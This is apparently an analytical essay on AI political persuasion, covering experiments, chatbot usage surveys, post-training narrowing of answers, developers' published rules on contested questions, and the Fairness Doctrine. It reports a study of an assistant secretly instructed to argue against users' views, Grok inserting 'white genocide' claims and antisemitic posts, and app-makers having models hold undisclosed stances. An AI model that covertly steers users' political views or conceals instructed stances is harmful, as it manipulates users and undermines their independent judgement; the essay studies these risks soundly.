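Recent studies of AI persuasion have mostly tested what happens when people hear only one side. In the largest study considered here, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. They instructed 19 language models to argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

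Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 percentage points (41%) more than reading its message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so part of the advantage may come from hearing more arguments rather than from being able to reply. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

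Giving the models personal information about participants increased their persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. Telling them to provide facts and evidence helped more, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told simply to be persuasive. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign material. In the first experiment, a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The video lasted at most a minute, so the experiment compared two ways of campaigning, not arguments of equal length. Asking the models to use facts made no clear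 difference overall and made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so this instruction may not work for every model, although it worked in the British experiments.

The toughest comparison with humans comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

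The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. A debater typically took a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

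Participants were bad at noticing when those claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Unlike the judge in the courtroom example, these participants could neither trust the evidence nor absorb all of it.

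A rival would have a reason to check those claims, but checking might not be enough. If people respond mainly to the number of claims, a careful opponent who corrects three errors may lose to a speaker who has made thirty-seven claims. None of these experiments tested that directly, and the outcome probably depends on whether the audience stops believing a speaker after the first exposed error.

The effects also faded. When participants answered the same questions again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Forgetting may explain most of this. But people also spent those months reading news and talking to others, some of whom presumably disagreed with what the AI had told them, and hearing these rival views may have weakened its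 effect. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

If someone has already acted on an opinion, it matters less that the opinion later fades. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 points more likely to sign a real petition with their own name and email address. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A rival who only answers the arguments might therefore have less effect on what supporters do. A signature also counts immediately, so an objection that reaches a supporter the next day comes too late unless she can withdraw her signature.

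### Two persuaders and one listener

In all four of these AI studies, each conversation had one persuader. The debaters and the AI systems competed, but they talked to different people. The results therefore measure one-sided exposure, and they do not show what happens when a person hears an AI argue for a policy and then hears somebody argue against it.

The framing experiments give reasons to doubt that the effect of hearing both sides is one side's effect minus the other's. If an AI alone moves opinion 13 points one way and a debater alone moves it 8 points the other way, hearing both may not leave the AI's side 5 points ahead. Two strong arguments may cancel out completely, and a weak reply can do worse than no reply. The order may also matter, since someone who has just spent a quarter of an hour being persuaded might read the reply less generously.

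If chatbots are much better persuaders than people, the obvious way to counter one is with another. Both sides of a campaign could use one, and small charities could afford the kind of advocacy that only large organisations can buy now. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that if both sides depend on the same few AI companies, those companies gain power over the contest, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A parents' union and a business lobby might then disagree about nursery hours through two copies of the same model, and neither could make an argument that the model's developer had ruled out.

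## Do chatbot users hear only one voice?

Participants in the AI persuasion experiments heard one side because the researchers set up the conversations that way. Ordinary chatbot users also read the news, talk to friends and get leaflets through the door. They can open a second chatbot, ask the first for the opposing case, or tell it that it is wrong. If they hear other voices often enough, the lack of a rival in the conversation matters much less.

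### Other sources and other chatbots

Very few people rely on chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across the markets it surveys use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call AI their main source. Press Gazette notes that weekly use is not rising in the UK or the US. These users tend to follow the news closely already. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day.

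*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that about half use chatbots but only 13% use them for news. About four in ten use them to search for information. That figure is probably a better guide to how many people might ask a chatbot what working parents want from childcare policy, because they may not think of that question as news.

Chatbots can also lead people to other sources. Across 27 markets, 4% of people told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story. Only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so the 4% is more than four in ten of those users, if they remember their habits correctly. Most chatbot users also use search engines. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* cites data showing a 95%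 overlap between Google and ChatGPT users. But a search is no longer a fully independent check on a chatbot, because six in ten American adults read the AI summaries that appear above the results.

Estimates of how many people use several chatbots seem to conflict because surveys define use differently. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed a tech-savvy sample and found that only 17.6% used a single platform. *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (Kaye, 2026), a survey of 1,000 weekly users for the AI company Inflection, found that they had regularly used an average of 4.2 chatbots at some point. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), the shares of adults who ever use each chatbot add up to 116%. Since only about half of adults use any, the average user uses more than two.

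The number of chatbots per user falls as the definition of use gets stricter. In Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), 50% of adults had used an AI service in the past week, and the figures for individual services add up to 83%, or about 1.7 services per user. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) counted only phone apps that people opened at least five times in a month. By that measure, 86% of American users had one chatbot, 11% had two and 3% had more. The median number that Kaye's enthusiasts used daily was also one.

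Many people, then, have tried several chatbots, but most seem to have one they normally ask. Apptopia's data would miss somebody who uses ChatGPT on her phone and Copilot at work. More importantly, none of these figures measures how often people put the same political question to two chatbots, which they would have to do to compare the answers.

A user with only one chatbot can still question it. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% report asking follow-up questions, the most common use. But users have to think of those questions themselves. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* describes people who mostly want information rather than recommendations, and who want more information near elections. People who come for basic information may not know what else to ask.

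### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

A chatbot may persuade people much less in ordinary use than in experiments that require them to discuss a particular topic. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built an assistant with web search and other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

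The topic was universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The researchers expected persuasion to be easier on this topic because few Americans have firm views on it and conversations about jobs or money offer natural chances to mention it. After participants had used the assistant for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version secretly instructed to argue briefly against their existing view of basic income, at most once per conversation and only where the subject fitted. Another 1,106 used the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 did too, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

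On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert version moved opinion by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to pass the researchers' preregistered test, while the open conversation's effect was 0.36.

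Velez and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how rarely basic income came up. The assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers began showing all participants an economics story and suggesting economic topics to discuss. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. The assistant would have had fewer chances to raise other political subjects, since immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion for 0.04%. People using commercial chatbots don't discuss politics much either. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, and about 0.5% concerned elections or voting.

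Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the message also had little effect on people who received it. When the researchers adjusted for participants who never heard the argument, the estimated effect only doubled, to 0.068. They also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would find. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The researchers suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

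To get a larger effect, a company would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and users might notice. Participants rated even this restrained version slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

The experiment cannot show whether news, friends and other chatbots protected these people, because the researchers left all three groups' access to these rival voices unchanged. A test might send opposing articles to half of the covert group and see whether they moved less. Rival voices were also just as available during those eight weeks to the people who then had the open conversation, and it still moved them by 21 points.

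The researchers measured that 21-point shift immediately, before anyone else could reply to the chatbot, whereas some covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Among participants who had an opening for basic income within a day of that survey, the covert effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as a causal estimate. The effect may fade with time, and people could have forgotten the argument or heard a better one. The researchers dropped a second survey, planned for four weeks later, because the first covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the larger shift lasted.

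The covert assistant also had to wait for a chance to bring up its cause. A user who asks what working parents want has already raised the subject, and the whole answer will be about them. Velez and colleagues accept that chatbots have the most opportunity to persuade when users bring up politics themselves. Their experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could swing opinion by slipping remarks into unrelated conversations, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of answers people ask for.

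### Separate products, similar answers

Consulting a second chatbot helps only if it provides something the first one missed. Researchers use the term "generative monoculture" for language models' tendency to produce a much narrower range of outputs than their training data contains. Models from different companies can narrow that range in similar ways. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites earlier work in which 27 models produced a significantly narrower set of claims than basic web searches did.

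Peter and colleagues wanted to know which ideas disappear. They compared "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models that developers had trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, a stage called post-training. The 29 models came from eight openly available families, plus fast, cheap models from four leading developers and one model specialised in climate questions. Each model answered 64 versions of a question about the best or most promising solution to climate change, 50 times per version, giving 92,800 answers in total. The researchers then sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

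Post-training made answers more likely to mention renewable energy and less likely to mention social, political and economic reform. For example, one base model produced a call for a transformation of society that would treat climate change as a matter of justice, while its post-trained version produced recommendations for renewable energy and carbon capture. The odds of an answer mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for a large post-trained model as for a small base model. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean 45 times as many mentions. If 10% of a base model's answers mentioned renewables, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise the figure to about 83%.

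The leading developers' models mostly followed the same pattern, although they mentioned nuclear power much more often than the smaller post-trained models did. Asking them to brainstorm before answering brought back some of the missing topics, but alternative economic systems remained rare. The specialised climate model kept more of the original range.

The researchers found similar narrowing when they asked about poverty and homelessness. Large post-trained models favoured retraining workers and a universal basic income, and suggested reforming landlords' conduct less often. Velez and colleagues needed a hidden instruction to make their assistant bring up basic income, but in these models ordinary post-training made it a more common answer to a question about poverty, and the developers may not have intended this.

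The design probably exaggerates how narrow a normal conversation would be, because most people don't ask for the best concrete solution in one sentence, and the models could not search the web. Not all narrowing is bad, either. Post-training is supposed to remove false and abusive answers, and renewable energy may be common because it is a good answer. But the choice between retraining workers and restricting landlords is political. If several chatbots leave out the option of restricting landlords, a user who consults them all may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Any political lean the models share would make this worse.

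Competition between AI companies doesn't solve this problem by itself. OpenAI and Google compete for users, but neither has much to gain from showing that the other's chatbot misdescribed working parents. Apptopia's analyst thinks people stick to one app partly because the models are so similar.

### Answers that nobody else sees

A union can publicly contradict an MP who misdescribes nurses, but not a chatbot that gives the same description to ten thousand people in private conversations. The union's officers could question the chatbot, but its answer may depend on the wording of the question and the information it has about the user. They would not know who had received a misleading answer, so they could not send those people a correction.

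Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and watch for changes in its answers. This would expose a pattern and let critics object to it in public. But the people who had already received the answers would still have to come across the criticism.

Users of the social network X can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, in a public discussion, and it posts its answer there for others to read and dispute. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Because the replies were public, strangers could compare them and see that something was wrong, whereas users of a private assistant would each have seen only their own odd answer.

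Most of Grok's answers attract no such attention. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 requests and replies from Grok's first three months on X, about 38% of which concerned politics. X displayed the median reply 44 times, and it received no likes, reposts or replies. A public answer can therefore go as unchallenged as a private one, although anyone who looks can still find it.

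X also has a system for organised objections, called Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading. X displays a note if raters whose past ratings differ agree that it is helpful. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Volunteers had written no note on 84% of them, and only 3.3% carried a displayed note, or about one post for every thirty answers from Grok.

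Those notes concern the original post. Grok's answers appear as replies, and volunteers rarely write notes on replies. The rules also prevent X from displaying a note that confirms a post is accurate, so if Grok wrongly calls a true post false, volunteers cannot use a note to show readers that the post was right. Volunteers had written 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's study, and X could display none of them.

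Wack and Warren describe research by Renault and colleagues in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time. Renault and colleagues also found that people who asked Grok to check posts leaned Republican and people who asked Perplexity, another chatbot on X, leaned Democratic. So even when two chatbots answer publicly on the same platform, their users may be different people who seldom see both answers.

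People may also react less angrily to a chatbot's correction. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 that relied on Grok. Personal attacks followed 36 of the users' own corrections and none of those involving Grok. The sample is small, and some of the Grok cases were only requests to check a claim, which are less provocative than telling a stranger he is wrong. The study counted personal attacks but not counterarguments, so we can't tell whether people accepted Grok's answers, ignored them or disputed them politely.

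### What a user has to find for herself

A typical user can switch chatbots in a minute, or take her question to a newspaper or a parents' group. But if she leaves because she disliked what the chatbot said about working parents, the developer may never find out, whereas a union that loses members has reason to ask them why they left.

A chatbot user can also compare views, but she has to ask for an opposing one or open a second chatbot. Most people regularly use only one app, and a second model may leave out the same things. It is therefore harder to find a chatbot that raises different issues than one that gives a different answer. A tenants' union will bring up landlords unprompted, but the models that Peter and colleagues tested became less likely to mention landlords even when the question was about homelessness.

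The public sees almost nothing of a user's private conversation with a chatbot, and she has no one with an independent motive to object to the answer she receives. People who would object unprompted don't know what the chatbot told her. The chatbot itself will produce objections if she asks for them, but it will stop when she tells it to.

How much she loses depends on the subject. On immigration or taxes, politicians and journalists will probably give her rival accounts even if she doesn't look for them. If she asks what home carers in a rural county want, the chatbot's description may be the only one she ever sees, even if she reads two newspapers.

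## What do developers' rules require on contested questions?

A developer could supply some of the missing accounts by training its chatbot to describe rival views. That would be internal pluralism, in which one company decides which views its chatbot describes. Several developers have published rules along these lines. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. Anthropic's are in a constitution for its model, Claude, and in separate posts about politics.

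These documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from what a user gets. When OpenAI released the latest version of its rules in October 2026, it said that its models did not yet fully follow them.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave its models different instructions for different kinds of question. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should answer from the scientific evidence. If she asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a side. But if she asks whether slavery should be legal, it should tell her that slavery is wrong.

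OpenAI says that where people hold several views, its model should fairly describe the significant ones, particularly those that reliable sources support. The model should give the strongest arguments for each, and divide its attention according to how widely people accept a view and how much evidence supports it. OpenAI also forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. It counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering, along with avoiding a subject merely because it is controversial.

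A user who wants only one side can ask for it. In OpenAI's examples, the model writes an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys and a critique of OpenAI. It also argues that Stalin was a good leader, though it mentions the millions of deaths.

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority to determine who can change these defaults. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by the instructions it sends to particular products, then those of businesses that build apps on its models, then those of users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. Objectivity and the willingness to argue any side are user-level rules, so an app's maker or a user can override them, but only explicitly. A user who mentions her trade union, for example, has not asked for an answer from a trade unionist's point of view. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a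 change of stance should be easy to see.

App-makers have considerable freedom under this system. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it says no. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI bans some forms of intentional deception by its customers, and it promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own system messages in ChatGPT.

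Since 2024, OpenAI has become more willing to let its models persuade people who ask for it. The 2024 version of its Model Spec included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By October 2025, if a user said that taxes were bad and challenged the model to change her mind, the rules did not allow it to reply that it wasn't there to convince her. The rules are stricter about persuading people who have not asked. The February 2025 version banned helping with the targeted manipulation of political views, and neither users nor app-makers could override that ban, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

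OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record smaller changes, including an August 2026 clarification of how models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on 29 October 2026, with a new structure built around five values, including human agency, which covers people's freedom to form their own views. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and app-makers can explicitly ask for a viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they prefer. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

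The ban on guessing may become harder to apply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. A model that remembers a user's union meetings should consider them when helping her plan her week but ignore them when she asks about wages.

### Anthropic and the other developers

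Anthropic's rules for its own products are close to OpenAI's. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. When asked, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints. Anthropic also wants it to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. This test comes closer than anything in OpenAI's rules to Saward's idea that the people a claim describes should judge it, although Claude can try to pass without consulting any of them.

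Anthropic also trains Claude on character traits, written as first-person statements, by rewarding answers that match them more closely. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints. A third is to believe, on topics that might involve biases, that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives".

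The traits and the behaviours sometimes conflict. One trait rules out rhetoric that people could use for political advertisements, yet a campaign would want a strong case for a policy. By April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) counted writing campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should help with. Anthropic calls its work on traits experimental and regularly revises them, so the older wording may no longer reflect what it wants.

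Anthropic's January 2026 constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people across political divides. It says Claude should generally keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself, and if a user asks for one, Claude can decline to give it while admitting that it has a view. This reticence is mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people will dislike the answer.

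Like OpenAI, Anthropic lets businesses change these defaults in their own products. It says customers who build on Claude need not follow Anthropic's political standards and can configure the model to reflect their own values, within its usage policy.

Other developers have published less. Google's statement of its approach to the Gemini app sets a similar default of offering balanced perspectives on political topics unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue, but one sentence in a launch announcement gives little guidance. In May 2025, xAI began publishing the standing instructions it gives Grok. That summer, it instructed Grok to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased,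 and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI deleted the last of these instructions in July, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. Any company can rewrite its instructions this quickly, but because xAI published its own, outsiders could see what had changed.

### Asking about the minimum wage

Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses this example, but their rules imply how a chatbot should respond to it and to some likely variations.

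| Request | OpenAI's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Should the minimum wage go up? | Describe the significant views and take no side | Give balanced information and offer no opinion |
| Write the case for raising it | Write a one-sided argument | Write the best case, in terms its supporters would recognise |
| I'm in a trade union. Should it go up? | Keep the same balance, since she has not asked for a union view | Keep the same balance |
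| It should be abolished, shouldn't it? | Don't agree just to please her; challenge her reasoning where useful | Explain other perspectives, but don't push her to reconsider |
| The first question again, in a restaurant lobby's app | Argue against a rise if the lobby has instructed it to | Reflect the lobby's view if the lobby has configured it to |

OpenAI's closest published example is a question about raising taxes on the wealthy. The model answers with a paragraph on the benefits, a paragraph on the economic risks and a sentence about weighing the two. A similar answer here would set higher pay for the worst-off workers against higher prices and possible job losses.

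OpenAI wants the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidence, but these two measures can conflict. If two thirds of voters favour a rise in the minimum wage while economists are evenly divided about its effect on jobs, the model could give supporters two thirds of the space or half of it. It could also divide the question, using research to address the effect on jobs and public opinion to address whether higher pay would justify any job losses. All three approaches are defensible, but they produce different answers.

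The companies differ most when users have already made up their minds. OpenAI wants its model to be a "firm sounding board" that is willing to disagree with users and challenge their thinking. Anthropic's trait discourages Claude from pushing them to reconsider. The difference may be small in practice, because Claude should still correct factual mistakes and OpenAI's model should still leave the political conclusion to the user. But a user who says the minimum wage should be abolished is probably somewhat more likely to be challenged under OpenAI's rules.

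The restaurant lobby's app is the worst case for the user, because the lobby's instructions outrank hers even when she asks for the other side's best argument. She can use a different chatbot, but only if she suspects she needs one.

### Who decides what is contested?

All these rules depend on somebody first deciding that a question is open to reasonable disagreement. OpenAI's example of a closed question is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. That example gives little help in classifying a harder question, such as whether landlords should need a reason to evict a tenant. Mowshowitz similarly argues that many of the new examples in the 2026 Model Spec have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

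A model that took sides only when public debate was settled would have balanced the arguments over slavery in 1850, when American senators, churches and newspapers argued on both sides. OpenAI now rightly tells its models to call slavery wrong. But that instruction rests on a moral judgement, and the company has to make similar judgements about questions that people still dispute.

A chatbot also has to decide which views are significant. A preference for reliable sources favours people who publish. Restaurant owners and trade unions produce reports on the minimum wage, but home carers in a rural county seldom do. Some of those carers might care less about the hourly rate than about being paid for driving between clients. An answer divided between supporters and opponents of a rise could be fair to both without mentioning travel time, which a carers' organisation would raise first.

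OpenAI bans omitting viewpoints in pursuit of an agenda. The ban does not reliably fix the narrowing that Peter and colleagues found after post-training, because that narrowing did not require an agenda.

The balance rules may not cover questions about what a group wants. "What do working parents want from childcare policy?" looks like a request for information, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on contested topics mostly concern what people should think or do. The nearest rule in the 2025 Model Spec does not apply to working parents because it covers less mainstream traditions and institutions. The model should describe these in their cultural context and with respect for the group. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about jirgas, councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities value them and why some of their rulings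 attract criticism.

Outsiders can at least object to the rules themselves, though OpenAI's staff approve the final text. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations from across the political spectrum. Publishing the Model Spec also helps critics tell whether a bad answer is a malfunction or intended. A union could read the rule about reliable sources and complain publicly that it disadvantages people without a press office.

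### Balance that misleads

Giving every view equal space can mislead people about the evidence. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it. Climate scientists were nowhere near evenly divided. Each reporter could defend her own article as balanced, but together the articles made a fairly settled question look open.

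OpenAI tries to avoid false balance by asking for proportionate attention, and Anthropic's constitution explicitly warns against it. Both precautions are sensible on questions of fact, but on questions about what groups want, proportion works against people whose views are not yet popular. When black feminists first challenged the women's movement, few people accepted their view, so a strictly proportionate answer would have given it only a sentence. People who hold an unpopular view can keep arguing for it until it becomes better known, but a model that follows current opinion will tend to give the view more attention only after that has happened.

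### Removing an objector

Anthropic has good reasons not to want Claude to challenge people's political views. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI systems to be persuasive, so a company whose model pushed millions of users to reconsider their politics would have a great deal of power, even if it believed it was only encouraging open minds. Many users would also hate being lectured.

Still, the rule does not bring in anyone else who could object. If a user misdescribed what nurses want in front of a nurse, the nurse would probably interrupt. Claude can offer other perspectives, but if the user dismisses them, under the rule it should leave the matter there. This restraint protects her from the developer's opinions, but not from her own mistakes or those of the last person she listened to.

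OpenAI's instruction that the model be a firmer sounding board helps her a little more. But the model challenges her because OpenAI wants it to, and OpenAI could weaken the instruction in its next revision. Unlike a nurses' union, which would object whatever OpenAI wanted, the model has no members or reputation to lose if nurses remain misunderstood.

### Can a chatbot be neutral?

Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible – But Here Is How to Approximate It* that no developer can build a politically neutral model. People disagree about what neutrality is, and bias can enter through training data, algorithms and users' interactions with the system. A model pleases one side if it calls a policy a "living wage" and the other if it calls it a "wage mandate". "Minimum wage" is better than either, but most choices about emphasis have no such agreed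 option.

Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight techniques for getting closer to it. Some apply to a single answer: a model can decline to take a side, present several reasonable views, or disclose its bias. Others apply to a whole system, such as treating requests from opposing sides consistently. A further approach, external pluralism, relies on the whole market, where models with different leanings could give people a choice without any single model having to be neutral.

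The developers' defence of neutral defaults does not depend on perfect neutrality. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to follow its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic argues that a model which favours some views, openly or subtly, fails to respect users' independence. Since a chatbot has to answer somehow, a default that tries to be fair seems better than one that doesn't try, and users who want it to argue for one side can ask it to.

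This is a good argument against chatbots that volunteer their opinions. It is a weaker argument for the particular balance a company chooses, because treating euthanasia as an open question and slavery as a settled one is itself a moral position. OpenAI partly concedes this, noting that its principle may be controversial because the model can stay neutral on subjects that some people consider morally wrong. Calling the result "objective" may make users less inclined to question it. "Our best attempt at a fair summary" would be more accurate and would remind readers to look for what is missing.

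### When broadcasters had to be fair

The United States required internal pluralism of its radio and television stations for almost forty years. Under the Fairness Doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out in 1949, a station had to cover controversial issues of public importance and give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. It could do this across its programming as a whole, and it did not have to balance each programme or give each side equal time.

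The justification was that more people wanted to broadcast than the airwaves could carry, so the government licensed a few and could ask them to act on behalf of the rest. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania radio station had carried an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a book criticizing the politician Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the FCC told the station to give it to him. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers.

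In the *Red Lion* case, listeners were entitled to hear Cook himself rather than the station's summary of what he might have said. The Court quoted Mill in support. The fairness doctrine thus required a station to let outside opponents speak on its own air, and no current model specification has an equivalent rule. The doctrine also required stations to raise important controversies unprompted, whereas a chatbot mostly responds to questions.

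Partisans also used the doctrine against their opponents. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) that Democrats had supported Cook's work and organised demands for reply time to pressure right-wing stations. For a small station, the easiest way to avoid such demands was to avoid controversy. By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the doctrine discouraged the discussion it was supposed to promote, and that the growth in outlets had weakened the scarcity argument for it. Congress passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it, and in August 1987 the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine.

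Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested the FCC's conclusion in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997). They found that the share of AM radio stations with news, talk and other information formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. If the doctrine had been discouraging such programmes, its repeal should have led to a rise like this. But AM stations were also losing their music audience to FM, and satellites had made national talk shows cheaper to distribute, so the repeal probably explains only part of the rise. The figures also don't measure the range of views on air. Much of the new talk radio was conservative, and a listener who kept to one station may have heard more politics but fewer opposing views.

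Broadcast frequencies were scarce, but a user can open another chatbot in a minute, so the case for requiring balance from each chatbot has to rest on users' habits and on how similar the products are. The risk that chatbots will avoid controversial subjects is easier to manage, because OpenAI already tells its models not to avoid a subject merely for being controversial. Cook's right to demand a reply is harder to reproduce, because he knew what the station had broadcast about him, while people don't know what a chatbot says about them in private conversations with others.

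### A federal test of neutrality

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

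The order applies only to what agencies buy, but a company may find it simpler to train one model for both agencies and the public. The order also illustrates the difficulty that Fisher and colleagues describe. Trump named "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of the dogmas that models should not favour, and gave no example from the right. A developer trying to win a contract would therefore worry most about complaints that its model favours the left.

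The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026. Under the order, a company can show that it complies by disclosing its model's standing instructions, specifications or test results, without revealing the model's inner workings. A document like the Model Spec can therefore help a company win government business, so companies have a reason to publish their rules and to word them with the current administration in mind.

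## Do chatbots lean politically, and how is that measured?

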